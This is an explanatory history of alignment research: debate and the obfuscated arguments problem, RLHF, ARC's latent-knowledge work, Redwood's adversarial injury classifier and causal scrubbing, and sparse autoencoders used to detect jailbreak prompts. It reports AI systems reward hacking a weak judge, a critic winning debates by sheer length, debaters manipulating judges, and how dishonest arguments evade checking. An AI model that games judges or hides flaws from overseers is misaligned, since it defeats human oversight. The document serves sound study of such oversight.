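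Ought ended the evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, which at first helped forecasters record and track their predictions. Elicit later became a research assistant that finds academic papers, summarises them and answers questions about them.

Ought made the change more because of feedback than because of any experimental result. In answers to readers' questions, it said that choosing the right test task had been hard when it was doing "pure alignment research". Plans for a product helped it choose, and users' reactions gave it better feedback. It also said that its staff liked building things. The difficulty of finding good tasks made any negative result hard to interpret, since a decomposition that fails on an artificial task may show only that the task was badly chosen.

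Ought kept part of the original idea. In its theory of change, it favours systems built from reasoning steps that people can understand and supervise over systems trained only on final results. It argues that nobody can check a forecast about the distant future in time to train on the result. Users' satisfaction with Elicit is evidence that it is a good research tool, but much weaker evidence that factored cognition could control an AI that wanted to mislead them.

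### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another way to extend human judgement, in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question and a person decides which has won. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

Suppose one system has written a large change to a company's software and a second is looking for faults in it. The second claims that a function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function to defend it, and the second disputes one step, a call to a library. Eventually they disagree only about which version of the library the company uses, which the judge can look up without having read the rest of the code.

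Irving and his colleagues supported the proposal with complexity theory, the study of how much computing power problems need. A judge with little time can check a finished sudoku, even if solving it would take too long. Problems with short, checkable solutions make up the class NP. But there may be no short proof that White can force a win in a board game, because the proof has to cover every reply Black could make.

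A debate gets around this by having one system play White and the other Black. If White can force a win, a perfect player will win as White whatever Black does, so the judge needs to check only the end of one game, even though a game of 40 moves with 30 options each time has 30⁴⁰ possible lines of play. A judge with limited time can therefore get correct answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. However, this result assumes that both debaters play perfectly, and no real system has the computing power to do that.

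### The obfuscated arguments problem

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported tests in which people played the debaters and argued about physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters found several ways to cheat, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. When debaters avoided the weak parts of their case, the researchers made them state explicit claims, one of which became the subject of the next round. When debaters said something ambiguous and later chose the meaning that suited them, the researchers added cross-examination. With AI debaters, this means saving a copy of the system when it makes a statement and letting its opponent question the copy, which has no access to the later debate.

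They had no rule against one trick, which they called an obfuscated argument. Suppose the question is whether a 600-digit number is prime, and the number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater says that the number is prime, divides all the smaller numbers into a hundred ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false. To identify a false claim, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If the honest debater guesses, the chosen range almost certainly contains no factor, and the dishonest debater looks right.

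Barnes and Christiano thought a judge would probably see through this example, but they could build less obvious ones for every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either, and doesn't need to. The debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. The debater argues that the claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way, and so on. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

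Honest arguments are often long and can fail because of one mistake, so a judge who refused to believe any argument like this would reject honest ones too. In a thousand-step argument with one bad step, a judge who checks ten steps at random will find the mistake 1% of the time. Otherwise, the argument will look sound. Experts often know things from experience that they can explain to a layperson only at great length. One honest argument about icebergs had more than 20 claims before the debater had finished a second branch.

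If the judge can check enough steps to find the flaw, the debaters could just write out their whole arguments, and the debate saves no work. Barnes and Christiano concluded that their earlier hopes had been "overly optimistic", and they expected the problem to limit amplification too.

Irving and others had warned years earlier that perfect play might be too hard to compute. The tests showed that people could easily exploit this difficulty in ordinary language. Barnes and Christiano explained what they had hoped for, why it hadn't worked, and what a solution would have to do, so other researchers could start from there. That made the failure more useful than that of MIRI's secret programme, which ended in the same year.

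### Human feedback becomes standard practice

Christiano had meanwhile worked on a simpler method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers train the first model to produce outputs the second one scores highly. Christiano knew the method would fail when people couldn't tell good work from bad. He wanted to get it working anyway, because amplification and debate need the same machinery and because few researchers would worry about the limits of a method nobody had built.

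Irving's first project at OpenAI, in 2017, went better than he expected, but applying RLHF to language models took about two and a half times as long as he had planned. He led the team that finished the first such project in 2019, and colleagues later used the method in OpenAI's products, including ChatGPT. Resolution, the nonprofit where he now works, calls RLHF "today's primary alignment technique".

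Critics think this success did harm. In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano's defence of the work, one critic argued that RLHF made ChatGPT a commercial product, and that ChatGPT had brought roughly $10 billion into AI. Christiano replied that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked nearly as well, and that people were mostly reacting to a convenient, free way to use a model that was already better than they realised. The critic then pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was apparently trained without RLHF and which the critic called "economically unviable". That would be good evidence if OpenAI and Microsoft had differed only in their training method, but the claim about Bing's training was a guess.

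Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the size of the effect than they first seemed to. When the critic explained that the $10 billion was a share of $200–500 billion in yearly investment, Christiano said he would probably accept the figure. He estimated that without ChatGPT's release, AGI would have come one to four weeks later. The critic expected a larger effect, partly because the new money would go more directly into AGI and might start a race.

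Another commenter thought Christiano's defence undermined itself, because his work achieved nothing if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, and sped up AI if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner can be valuable even if somebody would have done it eventually. This is true, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit, so people still have to weigh the two.

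RLHF passes Kuhn's test better than anything else in this history, because it solved a problem that people outside the agenda already had. But companies adopted it because it made their models more useful, so its spread is poor evidence that it solves Christiano's original problem, which was how to oversee work that people don't understand.

### The Alignment Research Center

Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session that April, he said he left largely because he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions. He was doing so at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) when Filan (2021) interviewed him that December.

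ARC's first report, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), asked how to get an AI to tell people what it knows. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Developers add a component that answers questions, and train it on cases where people know whether the diamond is still there. The component might learn to report what the AI knows, or to say what a person watching the video would believe. Its answers in training would be the same either way, but they would differ if a thief put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, which is when people need the truth. Christiano and his colleagues considered many proposed training methods and found a way each could fail.

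In 2022 ARC moved to a more mathematical question in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*. It wanted general rules for what it calls heuristic arguments. Unlike a proof, a heuristic argument can change its conclusion when someone adds a new consideration. For example, suppose each of two components in a network is active on one in a thousand inputs, and the network does something dangerous when both are active. Without further information, a sensible estimate is that this happens on one input in a million. If somebody points out that an earlier component switches both on, the estimate should rise.

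In the diamond example, a heuristic argument might explain why the AI normally predicts a picture of a diamond. Developers could then check whether a new prediction had the same explanation. If the picture appeared because of something placed in front of the camera, they would get a warning even if everything looked fine.

One of ARC's researchers has since written a personal account of the work's progress. ARC's current goal is based on what it calls the "matching sampling principle", the idea that working from a typical network's internals can be at least as accurate as sampling its outputs. Sampling is unreliable for detecting rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic on one in a billion inputs, a million tests will almost certainly miss it.

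The account illustrates the difference with the question of how many of the first billion or so whole numbers have an even number of prime factors. If someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 540, ordinary sampling gives an estimate of 54% for the whole range. ARC instead counts the numbers already checked and treats the rest as evenly split unless there is a reason to think otherwise, so its estimate stays very close to 50%. ARC never assumes that untested cases resemble tested ones, because a deceptive model might behave well only on the inputs that people test.

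ARC's best result so far is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network more efficiently than sampling does. It follows the distribution of inputs through the network one layer at a time. This is real progress on a clear question, and ARC can give versions of the question to academics who know other kinds of networks.

However, the guarantee holds only on average over networks with random weights, and a trained network's weights aren't random. ARC hopes to cover trained networks by following training and recording each new structure as it appears. According to the account, ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC has mostly put off work on checking whether a prediction has its usual explanation, and the researcher can't say how such a check would work.

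ARC has moved towards problems it can solve, much as Jessica Taylor recommended after MIRI's machine learning agenda failed, and has put off the part that would help with the diamond. That may be the right order. The admission about examples is valuable because it gives outsiders something to check in a few years.

### How researchers repaired debate

Debate recovered after researchers changed what the honest side has to do. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which a "prover" splits a claim into parts and an "estimator" gives the probability that each part is true. The prover then picks a part and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. If it is right, it gains points in proportion to the error. The debate continues on that part, and a person judges the last part.

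Suppose the prover offers ten claims, exactly one of them false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover uses the same trick in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from hiding the flaw, even though the estimator has not found it.

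Later rounds are worth more so that the estimator can't win simply by doubting everything. If it lies about a true claim, it must eventually return to the truth or contradict the human judge at the end, and an honest prover then gains more than it lost.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works under certain assumptions:

- **Stability.** An honest prover must be able to find an argument that doesn't collapse when its parts are slightly uncertain. Formally, if each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability *ρε* of being wrong, for some small number *ρ*. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most of them do has a *ρ* of 4. A proof with 99 steps, all of them essential, has a *ρ* of 99.
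- **Knowledge.** The prover must know the right answer to every part that it might have to defend.
- **Computing power.** The estimator may need more of it than the prover, and the bound grows by a factor of about eight with each extra part in a round.
- **Sound human judgement** at the last step.

Without stability, a dishonest prover still can't expect to win, but the method will reject some true claims. The proof therefore doesn't show how to recognise the long, delicate, honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano had worried about. Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's mind about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The method seems to fix the problem for questions with plenty of independent evidence, but nobody knows how many important questions are like that.

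An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers, now co-authors, found and corrected the mistake, which they could do only because they could read the proof.

Researchers have also used the assumptions as a list of things to investigate. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team describes starting with an argument that a system trained by debate would be safe, then turning each assumption in the argument into a separate problem for theorists or experimenters.

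*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improved on the protocol for the same kind of question. The critic can now either win at once by showing that an argument is too fragile, or pick a part to challenge. Suppose the prover says that two thirds of the papers on a topic support a claim, when at most half do. The prover must then have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, so a critic who picks one of the supposedly favourable papers at random has at least a one in four chance of catching the lie. If the prover says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, the critic can reject the argument as fragile, because a single error could reverse the result.

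With three levels of such arguments, the critic needs on the order of 64 (4³) attempts to catch a lie, while a full search would cover about 970,000 (99³) papers. Honesty is now the best strategy for both sides on every question, not just on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers to questions but no knowledge of how they reach them. All the earlier theory had treated it that way, so doing much better will require dropping that assumption.

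These theorems describe what ideal debaters would do, but training may not produce ideal debaters. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues for this reason that learning should be central to the subject.

### Debate with real models and people

Experiments with debate gave mixed results for years. Debate tended to help when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't, and it often did little otherwise. But these studies mostly used models that had already been trained, whereas the original proposal was to train models by debate.

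Google DeepMind has now tried this on mathematics problems. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to satisfy a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its score rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it directly for correct answers.

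The gain in accuracy is small, but its stability matters more because developers wouldn't know when to stop training on questions where nobody can check the answers. But the critic also learned to cheat by writing at great length, which won it almost every debate in early runs until the researchers limited it to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the default result of debate training. A single short critique also doesn't test the repair for obfuscated arguments, which needs several rounds of splitting claims into parts.

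People may make better judges than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. It didn't improve when a single AI argued for one answer. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The improvement in people's accuracy is encouraging, but guessing would have given 50%, and being right 58% of the time isn't accurate enough for supervising a powerful AI.

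Judges' biases are a particular danger because a debater can learn them. Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute found that debate can backfire when debaters exploit consistent errors by the judge, according to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026). Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show that a debater can manipulate the judge even when the verdict is correct. The debater can usually win with any of several honest arguments, and can choose among them to influence what the judge believes about something else. They reduce the effect by checking for small biases that persist over many rounds, but this gives the judge more work.

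*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols like these in production. The closest example may be in mathematics. Li and colleagues point out that developers have run large-scale training there in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

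## What did Redwood Research learn from testing its first projects?

Paul Christiano proposed Redwood Research's first project, and his habit of looking for the worst thing a system might do also shaped it. In August 2021, Redwood's staff of about six set out to build a story-writing system that would never describe anyone getting hurt. They could tell whether they had succeeded, because anyone could try to make it fail.

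### Why injuries?

Developers mostly judge a model by its average performance, which is little help in finding out whether an AI would ever sabotage the computers it runs on. A single failure could be catastrophic, and such failures may be too rare to appear in training. People might recognise sabotage by studying an output closely, but they can check only tens of thousands of outputs, while a system in use may produce hundreds of millions.

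Redwood wanted a harmless task with the same structure as preventing an AI catastrophe. The system would read three sentences of fan fiction and add a fourth that didn't introduce an injury. Daniel Ziegler, who worked on the project, called introducing an injury a "stand-in for some catastrophic behavior" in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). Most people can spot an injury, but nobody can write a rule that covers every case. Redwood's rules excluded damage to skeletons and robots, so labellers had to ask about vampires and the Terminator.

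Redwood also required that readers like the system's sentences about as much as an unrestricted model's, because a system that ended every story with "They all went home" would be safe but useless.

### How the training worked

One language model generated sentences, and a second model, the classifier, estimated how likely each was to describe an injury. If a sentence scored too high, the system threw it out and tried another. Redwood worked almost entirely on the classifier.

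Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe starting with 166,210 labelled examples. They then used adversarial training, which means searching for inputs that a model gets wrong and training it on them. They did this in three rounds and retrained the classifier after each:

1. Contractors wrote passages that they thought contained an injury but that the classifier rated below 5%. This produced 1,492 examples. The labellers called only 46% of them injuries, so many must have been borderline.
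2. GPT-3 reworded the contractors' examples, and the researchers kept the versions that still got past the classifier. This added 12,514.
3. Contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the score and suggested replacements that would lower it. This added 4,904.

### What Redwood measured

The filter could be very strict with almost no loss of quality. At the final setting, the system rejected any sentence with an estimated risk above roughly 0.2%, which eliminated more than half of the proposed sentences. Readers still preferred the filtered sentence 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean that filtering hadn't reduced quality at all.

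Ziegler and colleagues then tested the classifiers on 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The original and final classifiers each missed two. Adversarial training had made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, and most of the system's reliability came from the strict threshold.

The other test measured how long people needed to find a failure. Without the tool, contractors took an average of 20 minutes to find one in the original classifier and 44 minutes in the final one. With the tool, they took 13 and 26 minutes, respectively. The remaining failures also seemed milder. In the worst of ten failures sampled from the original classifier, a character is told to look at their hand because it's the only one they have. In the worst of ten from the final classifier, a woman who has just died sees her father in the afterlife, which implies that he had died too.

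Whether this counts as success depends on what one expected. Redwood had wanted a system that nobody could break, but the final classifier delayed a determined attacker by less than half an hour. One reader of the first announcement had hoped for an improvement of many orders of magnitude and thought a single doubling was probably the easiest one to get. Ziegler agreed that the team had a long way to go, but was pleased with the attack tool and guessed that it made finding failures about ten times faster. When Redwood measured this, the tool made contractors less than twice as fast, though staff thought it helped more with serious failures.

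### The correction

Redwood had announced the project as progress towards techniques that might substantially reduce the risk of an AI deceiving its developers. In September 2022, Ziegler withdrew much of this claim in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, writing that the results "fell well short" of the target and that the announcement's tone had been too positive. Redwood had added a note to the original post.

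Two follow-up experiments made the results look worse. The classifier had hardly learned from the adversarial examples. Even with the threshold for flagging an injury set at 50%, it rated over 99% of a held-out set of these examples as safe, though most contained injuries. A staff member also spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly, which the classifier gave a 0.10% chance of containing an injury.

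A reader replied that GPT-3 could recognise this injury if told to go through the passage sentence by sentence. Redwood answered that this was unsurprising because the attacker had built the passage to fool a different model. The fair test would be to attack GPT-3 with the same tool.

Ziegler listed three things that Redwood should have done differently:

- **Ask for serious failures.** Redwood had told contractors to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they naturally wrote about injuries that were barely there. The classifier never trained on anything like the exploding eyes.
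- **Retrain much more often.** Redwood updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tool, and many of them repeated the same trick. Ziegler suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the style of the attacks and was no better at recognising injuries elsewhere.
- **Choose a catastrophe that takes skill.** The classifier could fail simply because it didn't understand a sentence. A larger model would have understood more and scored better, but this would have taught Redwood little about alignment. An AI that hacks a data centre knows what it is doing, so developers should in principle be able to train it not to.

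The last mistake was the most serious because it concerned what the test measured. Redwood had recognized the difficulty by 2021, when Shlegeris wrote that the team would not count a missed injury as a failure if the story-writing model didn't understand that someone had been hurt either, but that it was hard to say exactly when a model understood. The paper counts missed injuries without separating those the story-writing model understood from those it didn't.

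Ziegler also said that Redwood had not shown that adversarial training doesn't work, since its own choices might explain the poor results. MIRI had been in a similar position in 2020, when Soares couldn't say whether the problem was the theory or the execution. But Redwood published its methods, numbers and suspected mistakes, so another team could give contractors different instructions and see what changed.

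Redwood next tried simpler tasks that a computer could check, because restarting the injury project would have been slow. Jacob Steinhardt, who advised on this work, later said the team stopped after several months of disappointing progress and should have been able to decide that after one or two.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood had meanwhile started working on mechanistic interpretability, and again it wanted a way to test its work. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues wrote in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* that researchers had paid too little attention to how well an explanation accounts for what a network does. Redwood said when introducing the work that the method starts from the idea that an explanation implies which activations one can swap without changing the network's behaviour.

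Suppose a small network reads a two-digit number and answers "odd" or "even". A researcher thinks that component A passes on whether the last digit is odd, and that component B, which responds to the first digit, has no effect on the answer. The researcher can test this as follows:

1. Run the network on 47, which it correctly calls odd.
2. Replace A's activations with the ones it had for 83. According to the explanation, this should make no difference, because both numbers end in an odd digit.
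3. Replace B's activations with the ones it had for any number at all, such as 60.
4. Check whether the network still answers "odd", then repeat the test with many other numbers.

Suppose the network is right 98% of the time before the swaps and 74% of the time after them, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The explanation then accounts for half of the network's improvement over guessing. Redwood applied the same idea to prediction error instead of accuracy.

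This is a harder test than switching off component A and seeing the answers get worse. That would show that A matters, but A could be only one of fifty causes. Causal scrubbing estimates how much the researcher's explanation leaves out.

However, an explanation can get a high score without being informative. For example, someone could claim that every detail of every input matters to the network. This claim allows no swaps, so it gets a perfect score. Redwood preferred more specific explanations but didn't try to define how specific they should be.

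### Why Redwood cut back on interpretability

Explanations that researchers had already proposed scored poorly when Redwood tested them with causal scrubbing. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall being shaken by this. They had believed they understood some of the behaviours being explained, but Shlegeris says the explanations turned out to "not look good at all".

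Ryan Greenblatt had reached a similar view by studying how very small language models decide whether the next word is "is" or "was". Interpretability researchers often choose a behaviour that looks easy to explain, but Greenblatt chose one that mattered a lot to the models' overall performance. The models added up many weak clues, including whether a word had a capital letter, and then applied corrections to the total, rather than using a neat mechanism. The only way Greenblatt found to reproduce the result was to train another model.

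In December 2022, during a week's break in Redwood's interpretability training course, Shlegeris wondered whether the work was worth so much effort. Redwood's staff had also been listing problems that people could solve only by looking inside a model. For most of these problems, the sensible first project didn't involve explaining the model in human terms. In a later project on detecting hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, simple methods beat the sophisticated ones that Redwood had developed from causal scrubbing.

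Shlegeris now says, "what we should have done is not do interpretability, basically", and thinks Redwood should have spent the time working out an overall plan for AI safety. But earlier in the same conversation, Shlegeris says Redwood should have behaved like biologists with the first microscope, looking at whatever seemed interesting and reporting it. These recommendations are hard to combine, because the first implies that interpretability was the wrong subject, and the second implies that Redwood demanded a practical use for it too soon.

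The evidence fits either view. Low scores showed that existing explanations were incomplete, which doesn't rule out complete ones. Greenblatt's study is more direct evidence on whether complete explanations are possible, but it covered only models with two to four layers, and Greenblatt warns that the results may not fully carry over to larger ones. Redwood also never published most of the study, so outsiders could check causal scrubbing but not the work that did much to convince Redwood's staff that networks were too messy to explain this way.

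Other researchers kept working on the problem, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) develops a general theory of when a simple explanation is faithful to a complicated network. Two years after Redwood complained about standards, the complaint was still common. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) says most interpretability studies use ad hoc evaluations, which makes progress hard to measure.

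### Could Redwood have known?

In March 2023, anonymous critics called the failure of the injury project "wholly unsurprising". Hundreds of researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend image classifiers. Even the best classifiers were still right less than half the time on a standard test when an attacker made barely visible changes to the pictures, and Redwood had allowed attackers to change anything. The critics thought that more reading, or more senior machine learning staff, would have saved much time and money. By their count, Redwood had received about $21 million, including roughly $14 million for its own operations.

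Steinhardt replied that one can say this about any ambitious project after it fails, and that people had also advised against many of his own most successful ones. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but handled it badly by trying to do two hard things at once, resisting attackers who could write anything and using a definition of failure that only people could apply. Because Redwood cared mainly about resisting attackers, he thought it should have started with a simpler definition. He also said that during the follow-up work the team lost a few weeks to a difficulty specialists already knew about, which supports part of the critics' case.

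The paper was accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, so the project succeeded by academic standards. But Steinhardt had the impression that the reviewers had mostly liked the human definition of failure, which Redwood cared about less. Their approval was therefore poor evidence that the project had achieved its purpose.

Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, said the team *had* reviewed the literature and talked to experts. He thought its most important error was growing too quickly. Redwood had planned to double its technical staff every six months and reached about 20 people, including interns, in 2022. Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had warned him several times about growing so fast. Thomas had worried that waiting for a clearer agenda would slow the team's learning, but he came to think he was wrong.

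Growth also made changing course more painful. The critics pointed out that Redwood had temporarily brought in 30 to 50 junior people to apply its interpretability methods shortly before deciding to move on. As the adversarial training and interpretability projects lost support, many staff left, some by choice and some because Redwood no longer wanted them in those roles. By late 2023, four full-time staff remained, and they had turned to studying how to safely use AI that can't be trusted.

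## Why did interpretability teams back sparse autoencoders, and why did some stop?

Redwood gave up on explaining networks in human terms as larger groups were becoming more hopeful about it. During 2023 and 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind put a lot of work into sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that represent a model's activations using a few features from a large set. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's team gave SAE research lower priority after a much simpler method beat SAEs on a task the team cared about. Some researchers now doubt the assumption that made SAEs seem necessary.

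### More concepts than neurons

Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several kinds of input that seem unrelated. In Inception v1, an image classifier, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gave polysemanticity as the reason for not explaining a network in the obvious way, by working out what each neuron responds to. This was the usual reason.

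Most researchers explained such neurons by superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature is any property of the input that the network tracks, such as being written in French. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the network gives each feature its own direction in the space of possible activations, almost at right angles to the others. A layer with 1,000 neurons has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles, but far more at nearly right angles. These directions overlap slightly, which causes errors when several features are active together. The network can tolerate this if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because then few are active at once.

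If this is right, a single neuron is the wrong thing to study, because its activation adds up small contributions from many features. But the same post describes possible causes other than superposition for a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. A network might have no more features than neurons, all at exact right angles to each other, and still have polysemantic neurons because the features don't line up with the neurons. Or it might not represent features as directions at all.

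Anthropic had first tried to build networks with more readable neurons by changing the function that turns a neuron's input into its output. The share of neurons whose meaning a person could quickly guess rose from 35% to 60%. However, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of that work, warns that the change may have hidden other features and made some obscure ones harder to read. The change also did not make existing models more readable.

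### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE leaves the model alone and tries to recover its features afterwards. It takes the activations of one layer, a list of numbers *x*, and turns them into a longer list *f*, with one number for each possible feature. It then tries to rebuild *x* from *f*:

> f = ReLU(Ex + b)
>
> x̂ = Df + c

*E* and *D* are matrices, *b* and *c* are lists of numbers, and the SAE learns all four. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or active to some degree. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, and *x̂* is the rebuilt version of *x*. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

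> loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The squared term measures how badly the SAE has reconstructed the activations. The rest penalizes the use of features, and researchers choose λ to set the strength of the penalty. They usually keep each column of *D* at length 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty to almost nothing by making *f* tiny and *D* huge. Some later versions penalize the number of active features, regardless of how strong they are.

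Suppose a layer has two neurons and the network uses three directions in it: (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for football and (−0.5, −0.87) for cookery. Neither neuron has a clear meaning. The first goes up for French and down for football and cookery. A passage with a lot of football produces the activations *x* = (−1, 1.73), which is twice the football direction.

1. An SAE that has learned the three directions multiplies *x* by each of them and gets −1 for French, 2 for football and −1 for cookery.
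2. ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0, so only football is active.
3. Twice the football direction is (−1, 1.73), so the SAE has rebuilt *x* exactly. The loss is 2λ.

The three directions sum to zero, so strengths of 1, 3 and 1 would also rebuild *x* exactly. But the penalty would then be 5λ, and the strengths would wrongly suggest that the passage contained some French and some cookery. The penalty pushes the SAE towards the simpler description.

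The example also shows why the features have to be sparse. A French article about football produces (0.5, 0.87), the sum of the two directions. The SAE finds the right features but gives each a strength of 0.5 instead of 1, so the squared error is 0.25. In a layer with thousands of neurons, the directions overlap much less, so the errors are smaller.

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from a huge number of unlabeled activations. Researchers then name each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly, or have a language model do so.

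### Why teams scaled the method up

*Towards Monosemanticity* tested an SAE on a tiny one-layer language model. A rater scored neurons and SAE features on a 14-point scale for how clear and consistent their meanings were. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater couldn't form any guess about its meaning. OpenAI had also found neurons hard to interpret that year, when its automated method could explain only about 1.7% of them by its most generous measure.

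In 2024 AI companies found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still worked on large models. Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified that feature, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every conversation. OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of hundreds of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, so outsiders could study features without paying to train their own SAEs.

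These results showed that many features looked meaningful and that some affected what a model did, but not how much of the model the features captured. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), the interpretability researcher warned that it might be very little. When researchers replaced one layer's activations with an SAE's rebuilt version, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Explaining a whole model would mean doing this at many layers. Bushnaq thought outsiders had missed the problem because most papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small.

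Leo Gao, who had led OpenAI's work on SAEs, basically agreed. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality". The leading researchers knew about the weakness while their teams were still working on SAEs. They continued because an SAE that could translate any activation into readable features would have made most other interpretability research easier.

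### Google DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported trying to find out whether SAEs were useful. Nobody knows a model's true features, so they couldn't check directly whether an SAE had found them. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as catching a model that only pretends to be aligned, SAEs should already let people do something new. They looked for a task that other people cared about, that they could describe without mentioning interpretability, and that seemed to suit SAEs.

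The team chose to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful, including prompts that use a jailbreak, text designed to get around a model's refusals. The usual tool is a linear probe. The team expected a probe that used only a few meaningful SAE features to be less likely to rely on irrelevant clues in the training prompts.

The researchers trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, a chat model, using 4,046 prompts. They then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that hadn't appeared in training. They also made some harmless requests look harmful, so a good probe had to distinguish asking for something harmful from mentioning it. For example, some training prompts quoted a harmful request but only asked how many words it contained, and some test prompts asked the model to repeat such a request in capitals.

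They scored each probe by how often it rated a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

- **Linear probe on the activations:** 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts.
- **A single SAE feature:** much worse, and unable to fit even the training prompts.
- **About 20 SAE features:** nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompt, but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.
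- **Linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations:** only about 0.001 behind the ordinary probe in training, but 0.048 behind on unfamiliar prompts.

The probe on rebuilt activations did worse because the SAE had discarded some of the information the probe needed. The team suspected that Gemma Scope's training data included too few conversations, so they trained the SAEs further on chats. This closed only about half the gap between the SAE probes and the linear probe.

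SAEs performed worst where Smith and colleagues had expected them to do best. The team said it wouldn't have changed course because of this result alone, but other groups had recently reported disappointing results from using SAEs to build probes, remove knowledge from models and steer their behaviour. Anthropic had found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting requests for help with biological misuse, though a better kind of probe might have removed it. The team guessed that the field had over-invested in SAEs and decided to deprioritise basic research on them. It kept SAEs as one tool among several and said it might return to them if somebody made progress on their main faults.

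### Did the test measure the right thing?

One can object that the test was unfair because it compared SAEs with linear probes on a labelled task, which SAEs were not made for. A linear probe learns from examples that people have already labelled, so it works only when they know what they are looking for, whereas an SAE can show them something they hadn't thought of.

The test provided some support for this objection. While comparing an early version of the datasets, the researchers noticed that one of the best SAE features for recognising harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before training the final probes, so the linear probe did well partly because they had used SAEs to clean up its data. They replied that they might have found the differences without SAEs, since another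 group had done so by looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe.

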